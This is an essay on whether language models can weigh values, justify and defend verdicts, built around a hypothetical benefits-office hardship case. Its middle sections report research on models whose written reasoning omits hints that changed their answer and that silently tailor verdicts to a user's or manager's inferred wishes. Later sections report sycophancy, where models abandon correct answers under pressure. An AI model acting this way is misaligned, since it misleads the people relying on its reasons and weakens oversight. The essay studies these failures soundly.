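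They applied the same method to people's answers in the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a runaway car should kill. One ranking accounted for 59% of the answers and favored children and pregnant women. Another accounted for 26% and favored doctors and executives. The answers split in a similar way, but they came from many individuals rather than from one person repeatedly changing their mind.

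However, the models were also inconsistent about questions with right answers. Some of the rankings inferred for DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third by population among 50 US cities, while the main one placed it 41st. Populations have a common scale, so this inconsistency is confusion. If a program gives inconsistent answers about carers, an office therefore cannot assume that they reflect two reasonable views. Wasson and colleagues also applied a stricter test than Chawla and colleagues did, and found that only 13 of their 60 sets exactly fitted any mixture of consistent rankings.

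Models may also rank options when they have no basis for doing so. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports near-perfect completeness for most models, but this is less impressive if they achieve it by inventing a rule. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), Hosseini, Khanna and Wang told four models how a person ranked individual items and asked which of two bundles the person would prefer. When the ranking did not settle the question, the models almost always chose the bundle with the best single item, even if the other bundle had twenty items. They rarely mentioned that this was an assumption.

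An explicit "not enough information" option helped on some tasks, but on one of them it led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose that option even when the answer was available. In the benefits office, a program instructed that preventing homelessness matters most might let a tiny risk of homelessness outweigh everything else combined, without reporting this.

*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, 2025) tested trade-offs that concern AI systems themselves, such as shutdown and deletion. Of 48 combinations of model and topic, 26 showed no detectable trade-off and only 5 showed meaningful coherence. These results are weaker evidence about the hardship case, because a decider can weigh other people's interests consistently without having consistent preferences about itself.

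### Grading the weighing

Testers need to assess how well values are weighed, as well as how consistently. Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to do this in *MoReBench* without marking conclusions right or wrong. They recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, who wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios. A criterion for the hardship case might be that the answer explains whether five months of silence weakens the claim to relief. Each criterion has a weight from −3, for a serious fault, to +3, for something essential. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets.

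*MoReBench*, a summary from the company Scale (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026), describes a test that mainly graded the reasoning models write before answering. Models met about 80% of the criteria on avoiding harmful advice, but fewer than half of those on integrating considerations and making reasonable trade-offs. In one example, students rely too much on an AI chess tutor, but restricting it might hurt them in a coming tournament. Gemini 2.5 Pro aimed for a system that "enhances learning for everyone" and did not address the conflict. GPT-5 mini acknowledged the trade-off and proposed adjusting the amount of help.

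Chiu and colleagues found almost no relationship between these scores and scores in mathematics or coding. They take this as a sign that progress in those fields does not carry over to moral reasoning. But the scores depend on how much reasoning a model writes down, since longer reasoning is more likely to meet a given criterion. For some commercial models, the graders saw only a summary of the reasoning.

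For comparison, one group of experts wrote high-quality answers of about 500 words to 30 scenarios, and another group wrote equally careful answers for the opposite conclusions. Even these answers averaged only 0.53 and 0.55 respectively, out of a possible 1. The difference between the two averages was not significant, which suggests that graders can assess how well someone weighs a case without favouring one verdict.

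In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (June 2026), Zhu and Lazar traced part of the low scores to the criteria. They asked models to write criteria for a scenario, as the philosophers had done. The lists from three leading models covered 83.6 to 89.0% of the philosophers' criteria, while the same models' ordinary answers scored only about 70%. The models also raised considerations the philosophers had left out.

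The wording of the criteria also affected the scores. Some criteria required several things at once, such as a solution that was "suitable and humane". Zhu and Lazar counted 44% of the criteria as breaking the benchmark's own rule that a criterion should describe what most good answers would include. Rewriting those criteria raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3.

This undermines the claim that models are bad at weighing values, but it is not strong evidence that they are good at it. A model that lists the relevant considerations has noticed them but may not be able to weigh them. Language models also proposed and reviewed the rewritten criteria, and more general criteria are easier to meet. After the rewrite, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0, almost the same as GPT-5.4. Either small models weigh values about as well as the best ones, or the revised test is so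 easy that it can't distinguish between them. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that without people doing the same analysis, nobody can say whether the models' original scores were above or below human level.

### The argument that there is no right answer

Even if a conflict between values has no right answer, that does not show that only humans are able to resolve it, because a human officer could not find a right answer either. Some people use the lack of a right answer to argue that humans must resolve these conflicts, though they accept that a machine can predict what will happen to the claimant. A choice without a single right answer can still have wrong ones. Two careful officers may disagree about the carer, but an officer who refused her because of her accent, or counted the brother's illness in favour of recovery, would be weighing the case badly.

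The argument supports a human right to choose the values. If several ways of weighting care against fairness are reasonable, somebody has to pick one, and the people who will live under the rule have a good claim to do so. For the same reason, the officer has no special claim to decide a stranger's debt based on a private view of carers. Wang describes how researchers simulated hundreds of policies for allocating donated livers. They discarded any policy that another policy could improve on in some respect without being worse in any other, and left policymakers to choose among the rest. An algorithm can rank the patients once people have chosen the policy.

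A better argument for needing a human comes from Chang's account of hard choices. She thinks that when the reasons favour neither option, people can create a reason to choose one by committing themselves to it. Sartre's student would be deciding what kind of person to be. Wang argues that current AI agents lack the autonomy to do this and can only pick arbitrarily. That may be right, but this limitation matters less in a benefits office than in the student's life. An officer should not settle a claimant's debt by deciding what kind of officer to be. The commitment that matters is the office's promise to treat the next similar claimant the same way, and a program could help to keep it.

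Wang also claims that AI agents designed as optimisers cannot identify hard choices. A system that adds up weighted scores always reports a winner or a tie. A system that lists every option that is not worse in all respects will include absurd options along with reasonable ones, because even a trivial benefit keeps an option on the list. He treats language models separately because they can label a choice as hard, but he thinks they are playing the part of a decider, not making a choice. This difference would not show up in their verdicts.

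### Finding the hard files

Wang suggests that optimisers use several sets of weights and treat a choice as hard when the weights favour different options. The office could apply this to the earlier calculation. Suppose its policymakers agree that making someone homeless is between 2 and 5 times as bad as a mistaken waiver, but cannot agree on a figure. If it is k times as bad, the officer should waive when the chance of homelessness is above 1 / (1 + k), which is 33% if k is 2 and 17% if k is 5. Every weighting in the agreed range therefore favours waiver above 33% and recovery below 17%. The claimant's chance is 25%, so her case is hard. It would still be hard if her prospects improved slightly and the chance fell to 24%, as one would expect from the small-improvement argument.

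As with the interpretation, the office could test the weighing by varying the file. Seven versions would differ only in how much she has left each month after rent and food, from £300 down to nothing, and the program would be allowed to answer "too close to call". Waivers should not become less common as she gets poorer, or depend on where the file mentions her brother, by more than chance would explain. The program should also answer "too close to call" mainly on files where good officers disagree.

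The office would still have to decide the files in the middle. It could treat similar claimants alike by adopting a single figure, such as k = 3, which would put the line at exactly 25%. But the claimant would then be on the line, and a very small change in the prediction, perhaps from one extra shift, would decide whether she had to repay £2,400.

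## Giving reasons for a verdict

The office will send the claimant a letter explaining why she does or doesn't have to repay the £2,400. Suppose the officer waives the debt and writes that her wages are too irregular for fixed instalments and that she cares for her sick brother. Most people would call this a justification, but the word can mean three things.

A supporting argument gives considerations in favour of the verdict. A reader can check it against the file and the rule without knowing anything about the officer, and an argument that relies on an invented precedent fails however convincing it sounds. A faithful justification gives a reason that actually helped produce the verdict. If the officer waived the debt because refusals involve more paperwork, the letter contains a good argument but not a faithful justification. A commitment is a statement the officer will stand by in later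 cases. An officer who has written that irregular wages rule out fixed instalments should treat the next claimant with irregular wages the same way, or explain what is different.

An officer's reason can explain what influenced the decision, support the verdict, or set a rule for future cases, and it can do one of these without the others. "She reminded me of my sister" may accurately explain the decision, but it doesn't support the verdict, and no office would want to apply it to future claimants. Another officer may think of a good reason only while writing the letter, and then follow it for years. A claimant deciding whether to appeal mostly needs the argument for the verdict, while an auditor looking for prejudice needs to know what influenced the officer.

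### Judging as making a commitment

Some philosophers think that taking on commitments is what makes something a judgment. In 1956 the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars wrote, in a passage McDowell quotes, that to call a state knowledge is to place it in "the logical space of reasons". Sellars meant that people who know something must be able to justify what they say. A person who shouts "Fire!" has to be able to give reasons for it, which nobody expects of a smoke alarm, even though the alarm responds to smoke more reliably than most people do.

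Robert Brandom, a former colleague of Sellars, developed this into a general account of what people do when they make claims. In *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism* (2018), he says that people who claim something commit themselves to it, and that others may always question whether they are entitled to that commitment. Understanding a claim means knowing what it commits the speaker to, what would entitle them to it, and what it rules out. An officer who writes that the brother's illness makes this hardship exceptional is committed to the brother being ill. The officer needs evidence such as a doctor's letter to be entitled to the claim, and cannot also hold that caring for a relative never counts.

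Brandom (2014) credits Kant with the idea that judgments are things people are responsible for. As quoted in Metapsychology's review of his book *Reason in Philosophy*, Brandom denies that a special kind of mental process sets judging apart. So the account does not require a human, but it does require a participant whose commitments other people can track. The 2018 lectures mention the "challenges and prospects of artificial sapience" in computers.

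A language model is an awkward participant because it usually retains nothing from one file to the next. It may write on Monday that caring for a brother counts as hardship and on Tuesday that it does not, with no record of the first claim to reveal the contradiction. The office could fix much of this by storing the letters and adding relevant ones to each new file. Human officers also depend on files, especially when a colleague who made earlier decisions has left.

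A critic could reply that a program is never really committed, because it loses nothing by going back on its word. Part of this objection is about blame, which is a question of moral agency. But responsibility for a claim, in Brandom's sense, begins with owing reasons for it. An office can check whether a program gives those reasons and withdraws the claim when it has none, although defending reasons under questioning is a separate skill. Participants also have to keep track of what others are committed to. Someone judging a hardship claim should notice if the claimant denies receiving a letter that she thanked the office for in March.

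### How well people report their own reasons

Knowing how often people give faithful reasons for their judgments helps in deciding what to demand of a machine. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and virtually all denied that it had influenced them when asked. A study of 378 people choosing among four different nightgowns also found a preference for the right.

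In another experiment, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. The researchers cut a passage about the baby's messy crib from some students' copies. The cut did not detectably change the emotional impact students reported. But 86% of those who had read the passage said it had increased the impact, and students who had not read it predicted much the same effect. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their responses by applying general theories about what influences people, and that these explanations are accurate when the theory happens to fit.

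Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that their studies do not show that people can never report accurately. A later reanalysis of a related experiment found clear evidence that people did have some access to their own reasons. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects instead that people can introspect on a decision process but not on its psychological causes. On this view, a shopper who overlooks the effect of position has not failed at introspection. This objection may defend introspection, but the auditor still needs to know whether an officer refuses more claimants just before lunch, even if hunger was not part of the officer's reasoning.

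In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to secretly hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap immediately in only 46 of 354 trials (13%), and in no more than 26% when all later signs of detection were counted. Some explained their choice by citing a feature that only the rejected face had. Explanations for the swapped photographs were as confident and detailed as those for real choices.

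The researchers called this choice blindness. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had confirmed the effect was real, and not just participants being polite. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* reports that people could recall their original choices fairly accurately and still miss the swap, so forgetting does not fully explain the effect.

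Choosing a face is very different from deciding a hardship case. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people did a task closer to judgment, deciding which of two AI-written answers was better. In 200 trials, Wu presented the rejected answer on the next page as the one they had chosen and asked them to justify it. They missed 91% of the swaps. Wu also cites earlier work on moral and political attitudes, in which people immediately noticed between a third and a half of the swaps. People may keep track of their views better when they hold them strongly, but many still defended positions they had not taken.

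Wu ran a similar test on 15 language models by calmly telling each one that it had preferred the other answer. Nine models almost never accepted the false claim, while the other six accepted it in 4 to 33% of trials. The models had an advantage over the people because their original choice and reasons were still in the input. When the original reply contained only the choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, although six models still caught nearly every false claim.

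The psychologist Jonathan Haidt studied people who could not find an argument to support their verdicts. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* describes how he and two colleagues gave students at the University of Virginia stories about incest between siblings and about cannibalism, and asked the students to drink juice into which someone had dipped a sterilised cockroach. Haidt expected the students to react strongly without being able to explain why. He called this moral dumbfounding, and took it as evidence that moral verdicts usually come from intuition and that reasoning follows.

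The review *Moral judgment as information processing* agrees that moral verdicts can bias later reasoning, but that does not show that reasoning never shapes a verdict. Critics, including the psychologist Edward Royzman, have argued that many participants did not believe the stories were as harmless as the experimenters said. If so, they did have a reason. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* suggests that people learn that taboo acts are wrong without ever discussing why. *Just wrong?* tested non-Western samples with a changed method, in which participants heard three counterarguments and could then say that the act was wrong but that they had no reason. Officers often discuss hardship, so they are probably less likely to run out of reasons than students asked about incest.

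### Whether models report what changed their answers

Researchers test models in a similar way, by planting a hint and checking whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) applies this method to moral verdicts. The researchers took posts from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, kept only those where the community had condemned the writer, and added a sentence saying that an expert thought the writer was not in the wrong. If the model now sides with the writer but its reasoning never mentions the expert, the reasoning has probably left out something that affected the verdict.

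In the best-known study of this kind, published in 2025, Anthropic put six types of hint in multiple-choice questions. Its main result, as reported in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), was that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young then used the same types of hint on 12 models whose weights are public and found acknowledgment rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. These figures are approximate, because three ways of classifying the same answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

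A claimant would see only the letter, which may leave out reasons that appear in the draft reasoning before it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a model had given the hinted answer. In 55.4% of them, the hint appeared in the draft but not in the answer. The figure was 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B and 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested 15 models on questions about values, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each question came with evidence of what the user would like to hear. Sometimes this was a plain summary of the user's views in the message itself, and sometimes it was raw material, such as emails, that the model received through a software tool. The researchers counted only cases in which the model had taken no firm position without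 this evidence. They then checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to suit the user, which is stricter than checking for a mention:

silent tailoring = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records the decision)

If a program follows a preference in 50% of files and records doing so in 60% of those, it silently tailors 20% of its verdicts. All 15 models recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the preference or when it came through a tool. Silent tailoring was 3 to 21 percentage points more common with tools. Telling the models to cite a source for every piece of information narrowed this gap in seven of them, but in four of those seven, mainly by making them less open about preferences in the user's message.

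A benefits office should take this seriously, because a hardship file is full of emails and notes. If one of them shows that a manager is tired of waivers, it may lead a program to refuse the claimant without mentioning the manager in its reasoning. One limit of the study is that another language model did the classifying. A second one gave somewhat different rates, though the main patterns held.

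*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) comes closer to choice blindness. The researchers inserted a reason into the model's draft, for example that it should avoid naming Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. These reasons affected the answers, but the models did not report the effect.

The draft may also become less useful as a record. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

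### Whether explanations predict later verdicts

An explanation can leave things out and still be informative. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer to predict its answers to similar questions. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, about matters such as heart disease, employees likely to resign, and moral dilemmas. Other language models made the predictions, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

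score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an observer predicts 80% of the answers correctly without the explanation and 85% with it, the score is 0.05 / 0.20, or 25%. The models scored between 11% and 37%, so their explanations carried information about how they decide. But 5 to 15% of the explanations misled all five predicting models. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

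Models' own explanations were also more useful than explanations that other models gave for the same answers. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that models know something about themselves that outsiders do not. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no evidence of such knowledge. They trained two small models to predict how changes to a question would affect their own behaviour. Neither predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did after training on the same data. The two studies used different models and tasks, so both results could be right. Nisbett and Wilson made a similar comparison with people and found that participants' reports were no better than the guesses of observers who had only read about the experiment.

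Karvonen and colleagues also looked for influences that nobody had planted. In one case, 26 of 30 answers from Gemma-3-27B misdescribed what a short piece of code does because two of the code's inputs were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 answers made the mistake.

### Removing a reason

The benefits office can check the reasons in its letters by changing the file. Removing a fact that the letter cites should tend to change the verdict, and altering a fact that it doesn't cite should leave the verdict the same. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) similarly defines a faithful explanation as one that mentions a change if and only if the change affected the decision. The readers in the *Rabbit, Run* experiment failed a version of this test.

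Suppose two programs, A and B, usually waive the claimant's debt and cite her brother's illness and her irregular wages. Neither mentions her address. The testers write the file in 20 wordings and give each wording five sets of facts, making 100 variants. The results in the table are invented.

| Facts in the file (20 variants each) | Program A waives | Program B waives |
|---|---|---|
| Original facts | 18 | 18 |
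| Brother has recovered | 6 | 17 |
| Wages are steady | 17 | 17 |
| Brother has recovered and wages are steady | 5 | 3 |
| Different address | 17 | 7 |

Karvonen and colleagues say a change makes a difference if it shifts the rate of a behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and makes none if it shifts the rate by 15 points or less. By that standard, Program A relied on the brother's illness, since waivers fall from 90% to 30% when he recovers. The wages had little or no effect, because making them steady reduces the number of waivers by only one, whether or not the brother is ill. Program A was right to leave out the address.

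Program B is harder to score. Removing either reason alone results in only one fewer waiver, so a tester who removed one reason at a time would conclude that both were made up. But removing both results in 15 fewer waivers. Either reason was enough, so the letter was right to cite both. Program B's fault is that it leaves out the address, which led to 11 fewer waivers. Mayne and colleagues similarly criticize tests that vary one factor at a time, and their own questions could differ in two factors.

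Testers can divide the credit between redundant reasons with a method that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing the gains from cooperation. They average each reason's effect over every possible order of removal. For Program B, removing the brother's illness first lowers the waiver rate by 5 points, from 90% to 85%. Removing it after the wages lowers the rate by 70 points, from 85% to 15%. The average is 37.5 points. The wages also get 37.5, and the two add up to the full 75-point fall. For Program A, the brother's illness gets 60 points and the wages get 5. But each extra reason doubles the number of versions to test, so a letter with five reasons would need 32 sets of facts.

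Some of the variation in the results is noise. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects to existing tests of faithfulness partly because models may answer nearly identical prompts differently. The 20 wordings of the original facts show how much variation to expect from wording alone. Each program refused two of them, so the test cannot rule out a small effect of the wages on Program A. The testers also have to keep other facts fixed. If the brother recovers, the claimant could work more evenings, and a program might respond to her higher earnings instead of to his health.

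The test identifies which facts affected the verdict, but not how the program used them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that a program could pass such tests even if its stated steps leave out computation it used to reach its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) warns that plausible legal reasoning may hide biases from training. Changing the address in the file can expose a bias about addresses, but only if somebody thinks to try it.

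This test is harder to give to people. Different officers have to judge the different versions, so the results describe the group rather than any particular officer's letter. A program that keeps no memory between files can judge all 100 versions, so an office can check a program's reasons more thoroughly than an officer's.

People can reliably give a plausible argument for a choice, even one they did not make, although taboo subjects may be an exception. They do not reliably give their real reasons, so anyone who rejects models because their stated reasons may not be their real ones has the same ground for rejecting human officers. These experiments provide less evidence about whether people keep their commitments, but an office can check that by keeping its letters. If it waives one debt because irregular wages rule out instalments, then demands instalments from the next claimant with irregular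 wages, that claimant can point to the first letter, whether a person or a program wrote it.

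## Responding to challenge

A claimant who finds that her letter conflicts with someone else's can write back to object. A good officer works out whether her objection is sound, revises the verdict only if it is, and then applies anything learned from the objection to similar files.

Suppose the officer refused to waive the £2,400 partly because the file lists paid carers who look after the brother on weekdays. The claimant replies that the visits stopped in May and encloses the letter cancelling them. Her objection is sound because it is true and bears on hardship. If she writes only that the decision is a disgrace, her objection is empty. Tone is a poor guide to whether an objection is sound, since a furious letter may also include the cancellation notice.

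Even an objection that gives no reasons carries a little information, because a claimant knows her own life and may have noticed that something is wrong without being able to say what. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes sycophancy about facts as moving toward a user's belief by more than that belief's value as evidence justifies. By that standard, an officer can reread the file after an angry letter without being sycophantic, but waiving the debt after finding nothing new would be sycophantic.

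### Four cells and a score

Testers need both sound and empty objections, and both right and wrong first verdicts. An officer who never changes a decision looks principled if every objection is empty, and one who always gives in looks open-minded if every objection is sound. Testers should use files on which good officers nearly all agree, because nobody can say which verdict is right for a file like the carer's. They can produce enough wrong first verdicts by withholding the page that would have settled the case.

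| | Sound objection | Empty objection |
|---|---|---|
| **First verdict wrong** | She proves that the weekday care has stopped. Revise. | She says the refusal is unfair. Look again, and revise only if the file shows a mistake. |
| **First verdict right** | She shows that the letter misstates her rent by £10. Correct the letter and keep the verdict. | She threatens to complain. Keep the verdict. |

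The score comes from the top left and bottom right cells:

score = rate of revision after sound objections − rate of revision after empty ones

A judge who revises 90% of the time after sound objections and 80% of the time after empty ones scores 10 points, the difference between the two rates. One who revises 60% and 5% of the time scores 55, despite correcting fewer mistakes. A stubborn judge who revises 4% and 2% of the time scores 2. Sinha (2026), in *SycoBench-600*, calls a similar ability "correction selectivity" and found across seven AI assistants that willingness to update does not by itself imply this ability.

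The other two cells help to explain a high score. A judge might reread the file whenever anyone complains and notice its own mistakes without considering the complaint. This habit is useful, but the judge isn't responding to the objection, so it would correct wrong verdicts about as often after an empty letter as after a sound one. In the bottom left cell, a judge who waives the debt over a £10 error in the rent has treated one valid point as if it settled the case.

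Judges with equal scores can do very different amounts of damage. Suppose 100 claimants object, of whom 80 have right verdicts and empty objections and 20 have wrong verdicts and sound ones. The judge at 60% and 5% corrects 12 mistakes and makes 4 new ones, which leaves 88 right verdicts. A judge at 95% and 40% also scores 55, but corrects 19 and makes 32 new ones. That leaves 67 right verdicts, fewer than if the office had thrown every letter away. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives the general rule. Challenges improve accuracy only if

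share of first verdicts that are right < c / (c + k)

where c is the rate at which the judge corrects wrong verdicts and k is the rate at which it abandons right ones. The limit is 92% for the judge at 60% and 5%, and 70% for the judge at 95% and 40%. The office's 80% falls between them.

The score also doesn't measure what the reply says or whether the judge learns anything. After each revision, testers could add a few new files, some where the same point applies and some that only look similar. An officer who has learned that the brother's care stopped in May should check the dates on other care plans, but should not waive debts for everyone who mentions a brother. If a program depends on stored letters to carry anything between files, the new files would test whether it applies the lesson to the right cases.

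### Language models under challenge

Early experiments mostly challenged a model's answer without giving a reason. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites one in which the question "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers, averaged across ten models and seven tasks. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that in studies from 2023 and 2024, chat models dropped right answers on 10 to 80% of items, depending on the model and the wording. These figures are now dated, and a count of abandoned right answers leaves out how often a challenge leads a model to correct a wrong one.

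*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models in September 2026, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another model played a user who sent five messages, adapting the pressure to each reply, and a separate model judged the conversation. Across 390 scenarios, the tested models gave way to pressure without new reasons in 33% on average (range 14 to 46%). The judge never found a model failing to update when new evidence called for it. Sycophancy usually appeared after the first reply, so a test that stopped there would have missed most of it.

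The two rates, 33 and 100, are not comparable, so the difference of 67 is not a valid score for these models. The researchers made the scenarios hard by drafting each one twice and preferring the version on which a test model failed. The evidence, however, may have been too easy to accept, since a rule that no model breaks cannot distinguish good models from bad ones.

Telling the models to put accuracy first cut the average rate of giving way to 5%, but it made their replies colder. In scenarios designed to test this, the rate at which Gemini 3.8 Flash responded badly to what people had shared about themselves rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. A benefits office could have the same problem if its program rightly kept its verdict but sent a letter that ignored a sentence about skipped meals. A longer instruction that asked for warmth as well as firmness prevented most of the loss of warmth in four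 models, though the researchers had tuned it to their own test.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 240 short moral stories. They recorded a model's verdict, added one line from the user and asked again. Because models sometimes change their answers without pressure, they also asked again without the line and subtracted the rate of change they found there from the rate with the line.

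Models differed in which kind of pressure changed their verdicts. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often when the user was fairly confident of the opposite verdict, but only 4.7 points more often when the user mildly questioned the answer. For Claude Haiku 4.5 the figures were 13.1 and 21.7, while Claude Opus 5's verdicts hardly changed. An office that tested a program only with "are you sure?" could therefore buy one that often changes its verdict when a claimant says what the answer should be.

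When the user stated a confident opinion, Claude Sonnet 5 changed its verdict 25.5 percentage points more often overall, but 91.7 points more often on the ten stories that had most divided its earlier answers. Someone who is torn should be easier to persuade, but the user had given no reason for the opinion. This would probably happen on files like the hardship case.

Nine of the eleven models ran without visible reasoning, which may have made them look worse. Lee challenged four small open models with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and varied how much they could write before giving a final answer. When limited to a short reply, Qwen3-4B corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers to general-knowledge questions and abandoned 8.4% of its right ones. When allowed to write about ten times as much, it corrected 43.2% and abandoned 13.6%, so its accuracy rose by 5.7 points even though the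 objection gave it no new information. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that models yield more often when their first answer was wrong, and that reasoning protects right answers more than wrong ones.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the four cells. When a model had answered wrongly, the researchers showed it a note containing evidence. When it had answered correctly, a user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether it was sure. The last column shows the score calculated from their averages over four sets of questions.

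| Model | Revised after evidence | Revised after pressure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7% | 17.1% | 36.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 59.8% | 49.9% | 9.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.1% | 73.6% | −9.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.7% | 70.5% | −9.8 |

Qwen3-8B accepted evidence least often but still has by far the best score. Newer models have long overtaken these small ones, so the table is more useful for demonstrating the measure than for judging current programs. All four models were also less likely to accept the same note when the user presented it as a personal opinion. In a benefits office, that would mean discounting a true statement because the claimant made it.

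Ma and colleagues then trained the models to resist pressure, and this often made them worse at accepting evidence. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B's rate of giving in to pressure fell by 32.9 points, but its rate of accepting evidence fell by about 50. A supplier that advertises a program as resistant to pressure should have to publish both rates.

*Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026) found that on moral questions, nine older models followed an expert's or a majority's opinion about 37% of the time, whether it pointed toward the answer key or away from it. On factual questions they were more selective, following the opinion 40% of the time when it pointed toward the key and 32% when it pointed away. But before any pressure, the models' moral answers had matched the key only about half the time, as random guesses would have. A model that can't predict the key could hardly tell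 which opinions point toward it.

### People under challenge

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, after a group of his accomplices had all given the same wrong answer without offering reasons. People who answered alone almost never made a mistake. Those in the group went along with the wrong answer about a third of the time, although roughly a quarter of them never did. When one accomplice answered correctly, most of the effect disappeared.

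*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) adapted the idea for four older open models, with six simulated peers. The models abandoned 15.6% of their right answers when the peers disagreed among themselves, and 62.9% when all six gave the same wrong answer. Six peers with the right answer had a much smaller effect, raising the share of wrong answers the models corrected from 32.7% to 51.5%, partly because the questions a model had missed were probably harder. Anyone can see which line is longer, and the models' questions were much less obvious, so the 62.9% does not show that models conform more than people.

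*Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) reports a closer parallel. On moral dilemmas, the more capable models resisted a majority but yielded to a unanimous group, and one held its view more firmly when a single ally broke the consensus.

People also cling to first impressions after learning that the evidence for them was worthless. In 1975 Lee Ross and two colleagues asked students to distinguish real suicide notes from fake ones, then told them at random that they had done well or badly. Even after the researchers explained that these results were invented, students who had been told they did well rated their own ability higher than those who had been told they did badly. This is a failure in the top left cell, since the objection was sound and the belief had lost its support. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) describes a similar bias in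 language models, which tend to stick with their initial choice when they receive contrary advice.

Wang and Koch found another way in which models keep close to a first view. Their models moved 30 to 50% of the way toward an opinion close to their own, but only 7 to 24% of the way toward a distant one. The gap changed little after allowing for how persuasive another model rated each argument. Psychologists have long described the same habit in people. In a benefits office, this habit could be mistaken for balance, because a small concession on instalments looks reasonable even if the claimant has shown that the whole debt should be cancelled.

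Looking again often helps people, as it helped Qwen3-4B. In 2005, Justin Kruger and his colleagues examined the changed answers on more than 1,500 students' multiple-choice exams. About half of the changes were from wrong to right, and a quarter were from right to wrong.

Officials are harder to assess. In the UK, someone who disputes a benefits decision must usually ask the Department for Work and Pensions to reconsider it before going to a tribunal. In 2017 the department disclosed that it had been measuring this work partly against an expectation that staff would uphold 80% of the original decisions. In the year to March 2017 they upheld 87.5%, changing about one in eight. That would be an excellent result if one objection in eight was sound. But tribunals were finding for the claimant in most of the disability appeals they heard, which suggests that staff were too reluctant to revise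 decisions. This evidence is not conclusive, because people who persist as far as a tribunal are not typical and often bring evidence that the staff never saw. The expectation itself was a mistake, since the easiest way for staff to meet it was to ignore people's objections.

### More plausible text, or reasons

Some critics say that a model can defend a judgment only by producing more plausible text. In one sense this is trivially true, because a model's defence consists of text, as does an officer's letter. The stronger claim is that a model produces whatever sounds like a good defence, whether or not the reasons are sound. This fits the view that people work from evidence and models from word associations.

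Some results support the claim that judgment requires a human. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) gave models exam questions and, after each correct answer, showed the model a coherent argument for a wrong option. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4% of its right answers and Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 97.3%. Telling the models that they had written the argument raised the rate by 7.1 percentage points on average, although this did not make the argument any stronger.

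De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small Google model to argue about dilemmas from classic novels, rewarding the arguments that the model itself rated best. Its ratings mostly agreed with people's. After training, it wrote "must" and "should" more often, and it reversed itself less when the researchers swapped the order of the options. But its judgment did not improve. It sided with whoever was telling the story about as often as before, in 44.0% of cases compared with 45.3%, and became more likely to accept a user's framing.

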